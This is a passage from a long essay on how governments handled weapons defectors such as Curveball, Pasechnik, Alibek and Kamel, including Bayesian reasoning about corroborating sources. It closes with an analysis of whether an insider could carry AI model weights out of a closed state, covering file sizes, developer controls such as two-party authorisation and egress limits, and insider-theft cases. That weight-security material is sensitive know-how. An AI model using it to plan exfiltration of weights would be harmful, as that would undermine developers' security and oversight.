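The foreign service would not let the Americans question Curveball. It said he refused to talk to them and spoke no English. In May 2000 an American official met him for a medical evaluation. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several of his co-workers, and the evaluation was meant to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. This was a sensible test because it did not depend on his word, but the result was inconclusive. The official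 noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

In 2001 two foreign services pointed out a more serious problem. Satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the path that he said the mobile laboratories used to enter and leave the site. The analysts dismissed this, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence.

In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and worried that he was making things up, but added that his service would deny this officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", since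 he assumed that the agencies had other sources.

The agencies had very little evidence of the mobile laboratories apart from Curveball's reports. Their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, attributed its account of the laboratories to several sources and stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The sources other than Curveball were three people who had supplied one report each. One of them retracted his story a year after the estimate. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

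The estimate described Curveball as "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". By this the analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have understood that someone had checked who he was, what he had seen and whether he was honest. (Even "defector" was doubtful, and a CIA memorandum that December called him an émigré instead.)

That memorandum followed a heated meeting on 19 December. A CIA officer from the division that dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She noted that his reporting had improved while he needed help with resettlement and declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. The supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to certain places. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed and accurate and that another source had confirmed it. The analyst prevailed, and Powell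 used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003 without hearing of the doubts. Senior CIA officials disagree about how much their subordinates had told them.

After the invasion, investigators in Iraq questioned people who had known him. His supervisors said the office where he claimed to have worked on the secret programme had dismissed him in 1995. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 people. CIA officers finally questioned him themselves in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May. It thought he had lied to get permanent asylum.

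American officials could not have obtained his travel records from Baghdad before the war. But they knew about the wall, the false statement about his English, the foreign service's doubts and their own lack of access to him. The commission concluded that such a broad judgement could not rest on a single source whom the Americans had never questioned, even if they had no particular reason to distrust him.

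### Counting the reports

Bayes' rule shows how much one report should change an official's estimate. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain factory makes biological weapons. A defector then tells him that it does, and he judges that he would be four times as likely to hear this if it were true as if it were false. His estimate should rise to about 63%.

He started with odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The report multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12 in 19, or about 63%. If a second, equally reliable person says the same thing and learned it separately, the odds rise by another factor of four to 48 to 7, or about 87%.

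But if the second person only heard the story from the first, he would repeat it whether or not the factory made weapons. His report therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the official's estimate should stay at 63%. Five reports from independent sources would raise it above 99%. Almost a hundred reports came from Curveball, but they all relied on one man's word. The commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefings had given a false impression of confirmation by including frequent items on one subject, even when they all came from the same source.

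These numbers are invented, and no official could measure them so exactly. The factor of four is the hardest to justify. A man who wants asylum, and has some idea what his hosts fear, might tell the same story whether or not it was true. In that case the factor is close to one, and his report should hardly move the official from 30%.

Evidence against a claim should lower confidence in the same way. If the wall was four times as likely to be there if Curveball was wrong than if he was right, an official who had reached 63% should have gone back to 30%. The analysts gave the wall no weight because they assumed that Iraq might build one to hide the laboratories. They treated other contrary evidence similarly. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker cited "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as evidence that the production units were "well hidden". Because the analysts counted both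 finding laboratories and failing to find them as support, hardly anything could have changed their minds.

The analysts' original suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden its programmes from inspectors. The commission criticised them for letting this suspicion harden into a presumption, until they were asking for proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

### Were Pasechnik and Alibek independent?

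The two Soviet defectors fall between these examples, since both had probably absorbed some of the same beliefs at Biopreparat. Alibek also knew some of what the Americans thought before he met them, because he had delivered the Soviet reply to the protest based on Pasechnik's debriefing. If he had wanted to please them, he could have confirmed what they already thought.

Alibek's agreement with Pasechnik should therefore count for less than a fully independent report but more than a repetition. In the example, if Alibek's report multiplied the odds by two instead of four, belief would rise from 63% to about 77%. The right factor also depends on the claim. Alibek could have guessed what Pasechnik had said about the general purpose of Biopreparat. But he had his own experience of how a production plant worked, and a made-up answer about that would have been hard to sustain under long questioning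 by experts.

The second defector from Pasechnik's institute was most useful for learning what had happened there since 1989. As a colleague from the same building, this defector was not the best check on Pasechnik's account of the whole network.

The visits of January 1991 were a different kind of check, because the visitors could see the test chambers for themselves. The dents in the door were physical evidence that did not depend on Pasechnik's word. But the visitors' judgment wasn't fully independent of him. Davis had helped to question Pasechnik, so he arrived with a good idea of what the chambers were for. Someone who had not heard Pasechnik might have been readier to believe the story that workmen had made the dents with a hammer.

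Yeltsin's admission in 1992 is much stronger confirmation than another defector's testimony would have been, though even it was partly connected with Pasechnik. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Americans gave the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum on the programme at the end of 1991, and the CIA's earlier summaries had come from Pasechnik's debriefing. A Russian official who had only read the memorandum would have been repeating Pasechnik's testimony back to the Americans. But Yeltsin had also received a good report from one of his own deputies, and people rarely admit to something that embarrasses their country because of a foreign memorandum alone.

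Pasechnik had no first-hand knowledge of the stockpile, but Alibek described it in detail. Katayev's papers, which neither defector had any part in preserving, show that the Politburo was discussing the stockpile's destruction in 1986. The papers confirm that the weapons existed, but not the tonnages Alibek gave.

### One defector against another

Kamel's interview with the UN inspectors shows that defectors can disagree. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left Iraq before Kamel, settled in the United States and warned before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was getting close to a nuclear bomb. According to UNSCOM's notes of the August 1995 interview, Kamel had called Hamza "a professional liar" who was "useless" and always looking for promotion.

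The remark arose from the forged document that Zifferero had shown Kamel. Zifferero said that Hamza was "related to" it. The notes contain no explanation of the link and no proof that Hamza forged anything. Kamel suspected that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had forged the document.

Kamel had been in charge of the weapons industries and was well placed to know what Hamza had done there. He also spoke years before Hamza's warnings about the war, so he cannot have been trying to discredit them. But he was a proud man talking about a former subordinate who had fled before him, and his denial of the crash programme showed that his testimony on nuclear matters was unreliable.

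Kamel was more useful on Hamza's career than on his character. He said that Hamza "worked with us", had consulted him and had been based at a design centre in Baghdad, so an enemy had confirmed that Hamza was a real insider. Kamel also claimed that Hamza had failed to deliver anything, which was a reason to ask which projects Hamza had worked on and when he had left them. Hamza could have known a good deal about the programme of the 1980s and still have had no first-hand knowledge of Iraq in 2002.

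An insult from a rival like Kamel is weak evidence, since he might have said the same about an honest man he disliked. Specific details are more useful because investigators can check them. Evidence collected in Iraq eventually showed that Hamza's warnings were wrong. According to the WMD Commission, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. This finding does not show whether Hamza lied or sincerely guessed wrong.

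### True reports that nobody wanted

Governments can also fail by rejecting a true report. Davis partly attributed the scepticism he met in the 1980s to people's reluctance to think the worst of other nations. Some believed that the Convention had dealt with the problem. Many also thought that biological weapons did not work, since the Americans had given theirs up. They would have seen little reason for the Soviet Union to spend a fortune on such weapons.

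The deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 show how long such an error can last. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and seized the doctors' records. The CIA asked for help from Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to ban biological weapons research. For years Meselson sincerely found the meat story plausible. In 1992 he was finally able to take a team to the city to collect evidence. Its work showed that the anthrax had come through the air from the military compound, and he corrected himself.

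The same arithmetic explains why a sceptic and a believer can hear the same defector and reach different conclusions. Suppose an official gives a secret Soviet programme a 5% chance of existing, then hears a report that is four times likelier if the programme exists than if it doesn't. He should raise his estimate to about 17%. A colleague who started at 30% should rise to about 63%. Both have handled the report correctly. If the sceptic is at fault, it is for basing his 5% on an untested belief, such as the idea that the weapons did not work.

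He should also have asked which actions a 17% probability would justify. A one-in-six chance of a large plague programme was enough to justify asking for visits, looking for more sources and reviewing the supply of medicines, but not making a public accusation. In 1990 the British and Americans responded to Pasechnik's testimony by protesting privately and requesting access, which would have done limited harm if he had been wrong. In 2003 the United States used Curveball's testimony to help justify an invasion, which it could not undo when he turned out to be lying. Kamel had truthfully said that the weapons no longer existed, but this was unwelcome, and the invading governments gave it too little weight.

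## What was done with the men and their knowledge afterwards

After a debriefing, the receiving government has a record of what the defector said, but he still has the knowledge and can publish it, sell it or take it to another employer. Britain and the United States could not lawfully imprison men who had committed no crime there, so they kept the two Soviet scientists out of public view, found them work and let their families join them. Kamel's host in Jordan gave him a palace but no role.

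### Pasechnik in Wiltshire

British intelligence put Pasechnik in a safe house and debriefed him for several years, according to Zilinskas. The Times' obituary gives only "many months" of intensive debriefing, which fits the rest of his life better. He died twelve years after he defected, and The Irish Times reports that he worked for ten years at a government research centre before founding a company. That leaves two years at most for full-time questioning, though officials may well have kept consulting him after he started work.

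His name stayed secret for a little over three years, until Urban published his interview in January 1993. Urban wrote that the British press had never named him before, although a foreign publication could have done so.

Moscow had known who he was since the day he failed to come home, so the secrecy kept his name only from the public. It may still have protected his relatives. The Inquirer's *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear* reports that they joined him in stages through the 1990s, so some were probably still in Russia when the interview appeared.

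The research centre was in Wiltshire, at Porton Down, which is best known for its military laboratories. But the centre did public health work, and Pasechnik worked for the Department of Health. The arrangement made sense for both sides, because he could use his skills among colleagues who understood them, and the government knew where he was and what he was working on. Any restrictions he accepted in return are not public.

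He then founded Regma Biotechnologies to look for alternatives to conventional antibiotics, starting with a treatment for tuberculosis, whereas Biopreparat had sought a plague that antibiotics could not cure. In the autumn of 2001, after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, he offered his anthrax research to the British government. He died a few weeks later, on 21 November, aged 64. Christopher Davis, who had helped to debrief him, said the cause was a stroke (Saxon, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*).

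In 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, near Pasechnik's old home. Pasechnik's son then told reporters that the same people had poisoned his father, and asked for an investigation. The local authorities had attributed the death to natural causes and held no inquest. The lack of an inquest makes the son's suspicion hard to disprove, but the attack on Skripal came seventeen years after Pasechnik's death and is weak evidence about how he died.

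### Alibek and "Biohazard"

Alibek reached the United States in October 1992 and drove to an office in Virginia almost every weekday morning of his first year to answer questions. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman describe the sessions as more like academic seminars than espionage. One defence analyst told him, "We're only interested in what you know, not what you think could happen." This was a good rule, since Alibek was much more reliable on his own factories than on other countries' plans. But the officials asked mostly about which plants and stocks the Russians had destroyed, and he thought they paid too little attention to the genetic research.

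Debriefing also spreads the knowledge that the government wants to contain. Alibek's questioners came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of state, defence and agriculture, and he lost track of who they were after four or five introductions. Most of them could have done little with the technical details. William Patrick, who joined the sessions after two months, was an exception because he had supervised product development in the American weapons programme before it closed. Alibek felt that Patrick was the first American to understand him, and Patrick buried his head in his hands when he heard the Soviet recipes.

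The formal sessions were over by the end of 1993. A review of the book in National Observer (2000) reports that the government classified the records at its highest level and did not let Alibek have copies of the transcripts. The review is second-hand, but the records are still secret.

The US government did not announce Alibek's defection either, but this secrecy did more to protect relations with Russia than to contain what he knew. By his account, Moscow had demanded secrecy under the September 1992 agreement on visits, and Washington complied. Russian investigators nevertheless questioned nearly everyone he had worked with at Biopreparat. When he wanted to speak about what Russia might still be doing, American officials advised him not to be too blunt. One conceded that there might be "questionable activities" but said that diplomacy required silence.

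Foreigners still found Alibek. In the summer of 1995 a man who said he represented the South Korean government got his name from a mutual friend, telephoned him and offered him a lot of money to advise on defence against North Korean biological weapons. Alibek told him to apply through official channels in Washington and never heard from him again. Three years later French diplomats invited him to lunch to discuss biodefence, and a friend with connections to the Israeli government made a similar request. All three countries were on good terms with the United States, but Alibek was wary because the knowledge needed for defence is also useful for making weapons.

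He says he turned them away because he had a job he liked at a research company, his family was well provided for, and he felt some obligation to the people who had helped him escape. This account flatters him, but it is believable, and it suggests that his salary did more than secrecy to restrain him. Many of his former colleagues had no such salary. He knew of a leading researcher in Moscow who sold flowers to feed his family.

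By early 1998 Alibek was giving interviews under his own name, and *Biohazard* came out the next year. It describes the history and organisation of the Soviet programme, includes a map of its sites, and names many of the officials and scientists who ran it. It also describes the diseases they worked on, their accidents and how they deceived foreign visitors. Some passages give quantities and production times, but a popular memoir is much less detailed than working instructions, and Alibek writes that the complete recipe for one Soviet weapon filled twelve volumes.

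Alibek also says that most of what he told his debriefers "has never been revealed in public", yet elsewhere in the book he says that the details of his escape are the only secrets he has decided to keep. If both statements are accurate, either somebody else wanted the rest withheld or he did not think it belonged in the book. No record of an official review of the manuscript has come to light. The CIA requires its former officers to submit their manuscripts before publication, but it is not publicly known whether Alibek had signed a similar agreement. An informal review is plausible, because the government had classified his answers and so had an obvious reason to read the book first.

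Alibek says he wrote the book because some of the best scientists he met in the West thought biological weapons could not work, and he wanted the public to be prepared. The same message could encourage a government or terrorist group that had assumed the weapons were impractical. But Yeltsin had admitted to the programme seven years earlier, and Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo had already tried to make biological weapons. The book was probably worth the risk, so long as it left out the procedures.

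Publicity brought Alibek some danger. The summer before the book came out, he had a drink in a hotel near Washington with the visiting director of a Biopreparat institute. The director warned him that Yury Kalinin, their old chief, was saying Alibek would never leave if he came back to Moscow, and added that a killing there cost ten thousand dollars. Alibek found the idea of a hired assassin ludicrous, but he decided that his old colleagues were afraid of what he knew about their current work.

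*Man versus microbe* (Connor, 2003) reported that by 2003 he was a professor at George Mason University in Virginia and was campaigning for better preparation against smallpox. Four years later he was seeking new government contracts and raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times. By then the government had little more control over him than over any other businessman, and his knowledge of the Soviet programme was fifteen years old.

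### Kamel's six months in Jordan

Kamel expected to be more than a source. A month after he arrived in Amman, he told Fischer, a Time correspondent, in an interview that he knew every detail of the opposition inside Iraq and that the people were ready to join the army in overthrowing the regime. He also said he had met no Americans, although the magazine's sources said he had met CIA officials.

The same interview helps to explain why the exiles did not want Kamel. He said that units of the Republican Guard had put down the Shi'ite and Kurdish uprisings after the 1991 war. When Fischer then asked whether he had been involved, Kamel answered that he had been in charge of the Guard. Exiled Shi'ites and Kurds were unlikely to accept him as a leader.

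Western governments promoted Kamel for a while as an alternative to Saddam Hussein, according to the Los Angeles Times. Then the visits stopped and journalists no longer called. Ekeus, the UN's chief inspector, described him as "a man without a future". Alibek could work as a scientist after his debriefing, but Kamel's experience was in running ministries for a dictator, which no host country needed. It is not known whether any government offered him a quiet life elsewhere.

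Saddam Hussein promised to forgive Kamel if he came back with his family. Kamel accepted, although he had told Fischer that the regime would spend "the entire Iraqi budget" to eliminate him. Ekeus thought Kamel expected nothing worse than a beating, because he was the father of the president's grandchildren. In February 1996 Kamel and his brother drove back across the desert with their families. Armed men met them just inside Iraq and put the women and children in separate cars. Within days both brothers were dead. The Iraqi media said that tribesmen dishonoured by the defection had attacked the house the brothers were in, and that several attackers also died. The Los Angeles Times treats the details as unclear.

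There is no direct evidence of how this affected other Iraqis who were thinking of leaving. The killings gave anyone already abroad a strong reason to distrust an Iraqi pardon. For an official still in Baghdad, Kamel's months in Amman may have been just as discouraging, because they suggested that foreigners would court a defector for a few weeks and then lose interest. A scientist who only wanted asylum and a job could reasonably have hoped for better treatment than a general who wanted to rule the country. But he would have had few examples to reassure him, because the Americans had hidden Alibek's comfortable new life in Virginia and everyone in Iraq could hear how Kamel's exile had ended.

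### Visas for weapons scientists

The United States also made an open offer to Soviet scientists who had not defected. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, which became law in the month Alibek arrived, set aside up to 750 immigrant visas for scientists and engineers with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields. Spouses and children did not count towards the limit. Applicants did not need an American job offer, and the scheme was to last four years.

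The Immigration and Naturalization Service's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995), which set out who qualified for the visas, said they were meant to prevent the scientists' "migration into the employ of hostile governments". The rule limited the visas to people whose expertise clearly applied to weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary nuclear power engineer would not qualify, but a medical researcher might if he had developed something that could serve as a weapon.

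The best-qualified applicants often had the most trouble proving their case, because secrecy prevented them from collecting documents or testimonials. Meanwhile, people with no weapons experience submitted written statements claiming it. The Service therefore asked for each applicant's official Soviet work record and, where other proof was missing, consulted agencies such as the Pentagon and the CIA, which could compare the applicant's story with what they knew. Some of that knowledge presumably came from defectors.

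The scheme ended on 24 October 1996, according to the Immigration and Naturalization Service's *INS Final Rule on Permanent Residence for Soviet Scientists* (1997). The Service would have stopped granting approvals sooner if it had reached the limit of 750, so it probably approved fewer, but no published count has been found. In 2002 the U.S. Congress revived the scheme for another four years and raised the limit to 950.

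The Act neither required scientists to be debriefed nor restricted where they later worked. It could still reduce the danger by drawing scientists away from the weapons teams, whereas the American research grants kept those teams together. But far too many people had worked in the programme for a few hundred visas to replace the grants.

### Clear Vision and Jefferson

Some American officials wanted to test Soviet weapons themselves instead of relying on descriptions. In 1997 the CIA began a project called Clear Vision, which *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) later revealed. The agency's spies first tried to find or buy a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. When they failed, the agency built a model, and a contractor tested it with harmless substitutes for the germs. Intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other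 parts it needed to work as a weapon. The agency ended the project in 2000.

Project Jefferson, which the Pentagon also began in 1997, studied possible surprises in biological and chemical warfare. Early in 2001 its managers planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, to test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would protect against it. The Americans had been asking Russia for a sample since 1997, but the Russian institute did not apply for an export licence until August 2001. On 4 September the Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, confirmed that the government planned to go ahead, according to *Secret US germ tests threat to treaty* (Watson, 2001).

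Neither project seems to have started because of a particular defector's report. Miller and colleagues trace Clear Vision to intelligence that at least one country was trying to buy the bomblets, and the anthrax plan to the Russian journal article. Defectors still influenced how officials understood these events. The article came from Obolensk, where Alibek wrote that the work had begun in the 1980s as part of the weapons programme. Without testimony like his, the article would have been easier to accept as ordinary research.

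A defector may also have helped the CIA build its model of the bomblet. The CIA had no original, so it must have learned the design from some other source, which is not public. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) reports that the Soviet Union had copied an American bomblet after the United States declassified and published the design. If the CIA modelled a descendant of that weapon, it was partly rebuilding an American design.

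Officials disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed this work. The Convention bans germs in types and quantities that are not justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It separately bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The CIA's lawyers held that Clear Vision was lawful because its intent was defensive, and a review led by a White House lawyer agreed. After the tests, a State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it, and another official agreed.

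The anthrax plan is easier to defend, because the Convention expressly allows germs for protective purposes and Clarke said the amounts would be small. The ban on weapons has no such exception. The CIA could reply that it built its model for testing, not for hostile purposes, and that the model could not have worked as a bomb. But the model was useful only if it performed like a real weapon, so the State Department official had a serious case. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal".

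Leonard objected mainly to the secrecy, which had also weakened control inside the government. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that President Clinton was never briefed on the projects. They also said the Pentagon had not told the White House about a small germ factory it had built in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to show how easily a terrorist could do the same. Some officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run such projects.

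Clarke defended the secrecy on the grounds that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. But when reporters asked whether the disclosures had done any harm, she said she did not think they had harmed the programme. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an editorial published that month in an arms control journal, argued that other states would generally find routine declarations of defensive work reassuring. Learning of such work from a leak could strengthen the case within their own governments for weapons work. Soviet officials had told Gorbachev in 1990, without good evidence, that the Americans also had a secret weapons programme. A hidden American model of a germ bomb would have made that claim much easier to believe.

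## Whether a person could carry model weights out of a closed state

Britain and the United States could keep some control over what Pasechnik and Alibek knew, because the knowledge stayed with two men who had jobs and families there. Model weights are a computer file that exists separately from the people who made it, so a technician with a copy could carry as much of the model as the scientist who designed it. A drive holding a very large model fits in a pocket, so a defector's main difficulty would be getting the copy.

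### What the file contains and how big it is

A language model is a long calculation that takes text, written as numbers, and predicts what text comes next. Its designers choose the form of the calculation, called the architecture. Training sets the numbers the calculation uses, called parameters, by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The weights are the values of the parameters when training ends. A weights file consists mostly of tables of these values, and nobody could tell by reading them what the model can do.

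The file's size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, shrinks the file to about 0.53 terabytes but usually loses some quality. At two bytes each, a common format in training, the file is 2.1 terabytes. Shops sell pocket-sized drives that can hold any of these versions.

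The Iraqi nuclear papers that inspectors received in August 1995 came to almost a million pages. A typed page has roughly 2,500 characters, so a million pages would make about 2.5 gigabytes of plain text. The one-byte version of the Mistral file contains about 400 times as much data.

A copy of a model's weights is valuable because it saves its holder the expense of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the end product of everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy still needs hardware and software to run the model. He also needs to know its architecture, though RAND thinks he might be able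 to infer this from the structure of the weights.

### Who inside a developer can read the weights

RAND argues that a model's weights are easier to protect than its architecture, even though the weights are worth more. The weights are far too large to memorise and few people need to read them, while the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many people need to know it to do their jobs.

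Most work with a model consists of sending it inputs and studying its outputs, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that returns the model's answers but does not let the user copy the file. RAND places such interfaces at the third of its five security levels. It matched the levels to attackers of increasing skill and resources after interviewing 32 experts. The experts, who included government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, sometimes disagreed sharply.

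OpenAI said in October 2023 that only it and its partner Microsoft held the weights of its unreleased models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Other organisations used the most capable models through an online interface.

Code and research notes have circulated much more freely inside the company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express). OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared code store does not contain the weights. No outsider has confirmed this, but it fits RAND's point that engineers need to see code much more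 often than weights.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more about its defences. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls that the company introduced when it moved to a stricter security standard. One is two-party authorisation, under which nobody can access the weights without a second person's approval. This would be a serious obstacle for a defector, because he would have to explain to a colleague why he wants the weights while hiding his plan to leave, as Pasechnik hid his from the colleague who travelled with him to Paris.

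Another control uses the file's size by limiting how fast data can leave the computing environment where the weights are kept. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, a file of 1.05 terabytes would take about twelve days of continuous transfer, which gives the company's security staff time to notice and stop it. A page of notes would pass in a fraction of a second, so this control doesn't protect ideas. The building and the machines also need protection, so *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for standards covering the physical security of data centres as well as their hardware and software.

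Developers could also build the protection into the hardware. The weights would stay encrypted in storage, and only the protected hardware could decrypt and run them, so even the machines' operators would never handle a readable copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, suggests that such hardware could protect models in places where today's secure chips are not good enough. It presents the hardware as something to develop, and still calls protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

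These defences make theft by one employee difficult, but nobody outside the companies can say how difficult. Anthropic designed its measures against non-state attackers. A defector who acts alone is a non-state attacker, although he starts with a pass to the building and his colleagues' trust. If a foreign intelligence service helps him, he has a state's resources, which the measures were not designed to withstand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry. Some developers have promised to protect their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public promise.

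Security also slows research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI disputes that it neglects security, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. A closed state could order its developers to accept the delay, but it would have the same reason to hesitate if it thought it was in a race.

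### The record so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nearly two years earlier, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The two statements are compatible, because RAND's examples were leaks by people who had received the files legitimately. In early 2023, Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers when someone posted them online for anyone to download. In a more arguable case, Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither company could undo the leak, because other people had already copied the files. The leaks show how quickly weights spread once a single recipient breaks the rules. They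 are weak evidence about whether an employee could remove weights that a company is trying hard to protect, because both companies had already given the files to outsiders.

No theft of weights has been confirmed since December 2025 either, though AI companies have had several other breaches. The Indian Express reports that researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, got into some of OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026, including its shared code repository. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to internal discussions at Anthropic about sensitive details of models. Anthropic's account of the data involved mentioned only business contacts and basic user records. Earlier, in 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages.

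The lack of recorded thefts is only moderately reassuring. It is better evidence that nobody has stolen and released the weights of a leading model than that nobody has stolen any, because a theft would probably become known if the thief published or sold the weights. Otherwise, a developer may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company or government that did notice might say nothing. An intelligence service that had obtained a rival's weights would not announce it.

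### What employees have taken

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's specialised chips, the network equipment that connects them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

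While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, his company wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He was offering investors both the papers and his experience of the system they described. A. Q. Khan offered the same combination in Pakistan, but he had government support. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the alleged secrets to anyone, and his lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work.

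In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but Chhabria thought that too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft.

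Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are a government decision and do not revive the espionage charges, which required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

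Courts have tested much less of what Elon Musk's company xAI alleges against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, claiming that OpenAI was behind the theft of its trade secrets. The claims concerned source code and other confidential information. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good on 15 June. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), or that OpenAI was connected to the alleged theft, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The ruling does not settle what Li did.

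In a more recent case, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October 2026 and charged him over an alleged attempt to record conversations with a device hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say executives used the room to discuss research, unreleased products and dealings with governments (National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

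The allegations against Alfozan are unproven. His lawyer told The National that they seemed wholly out of character, and stressed that the charge is illegal recording, not stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). Nobody has publicly established that the Saudi government was involved.

All three cases involved designs, code or conversation, not model weights. Developers may guard their weights better, or the accused may have wanted something else. Ding planned to build a computing system, for which a finished model would have been little use. He also copied far less data than a set of weights contains. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 5 megabytes, and diagrams would not bring them anywhere near a terabyte. His year of unnoticed copying is therefore weak evidence on whether a company would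 overlook a transfer thousands of times larger.

The accused men also lived in an open country. Ding travelled to China and back while he worked for Google, and he could resign whenever he liked. None of them was a defector, because the United States was not trying to stop them from leaving.

### What changes in a closed state

Closed states usually restrict travel most tightly for staff with valuable knowledge. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards The Information, an American news site, reported that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described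 a ban on everyone in the field.

Such limits would stop many potential defectors, but the Soviet Union had much stricter ones and still lost Pasechnik on an official trip. A government that wants its scientists to buy foreign equipment or attend conferences abroad has to let some of them travel. But it can choose people who leave their families at home, and it can search their luggage for a drive.

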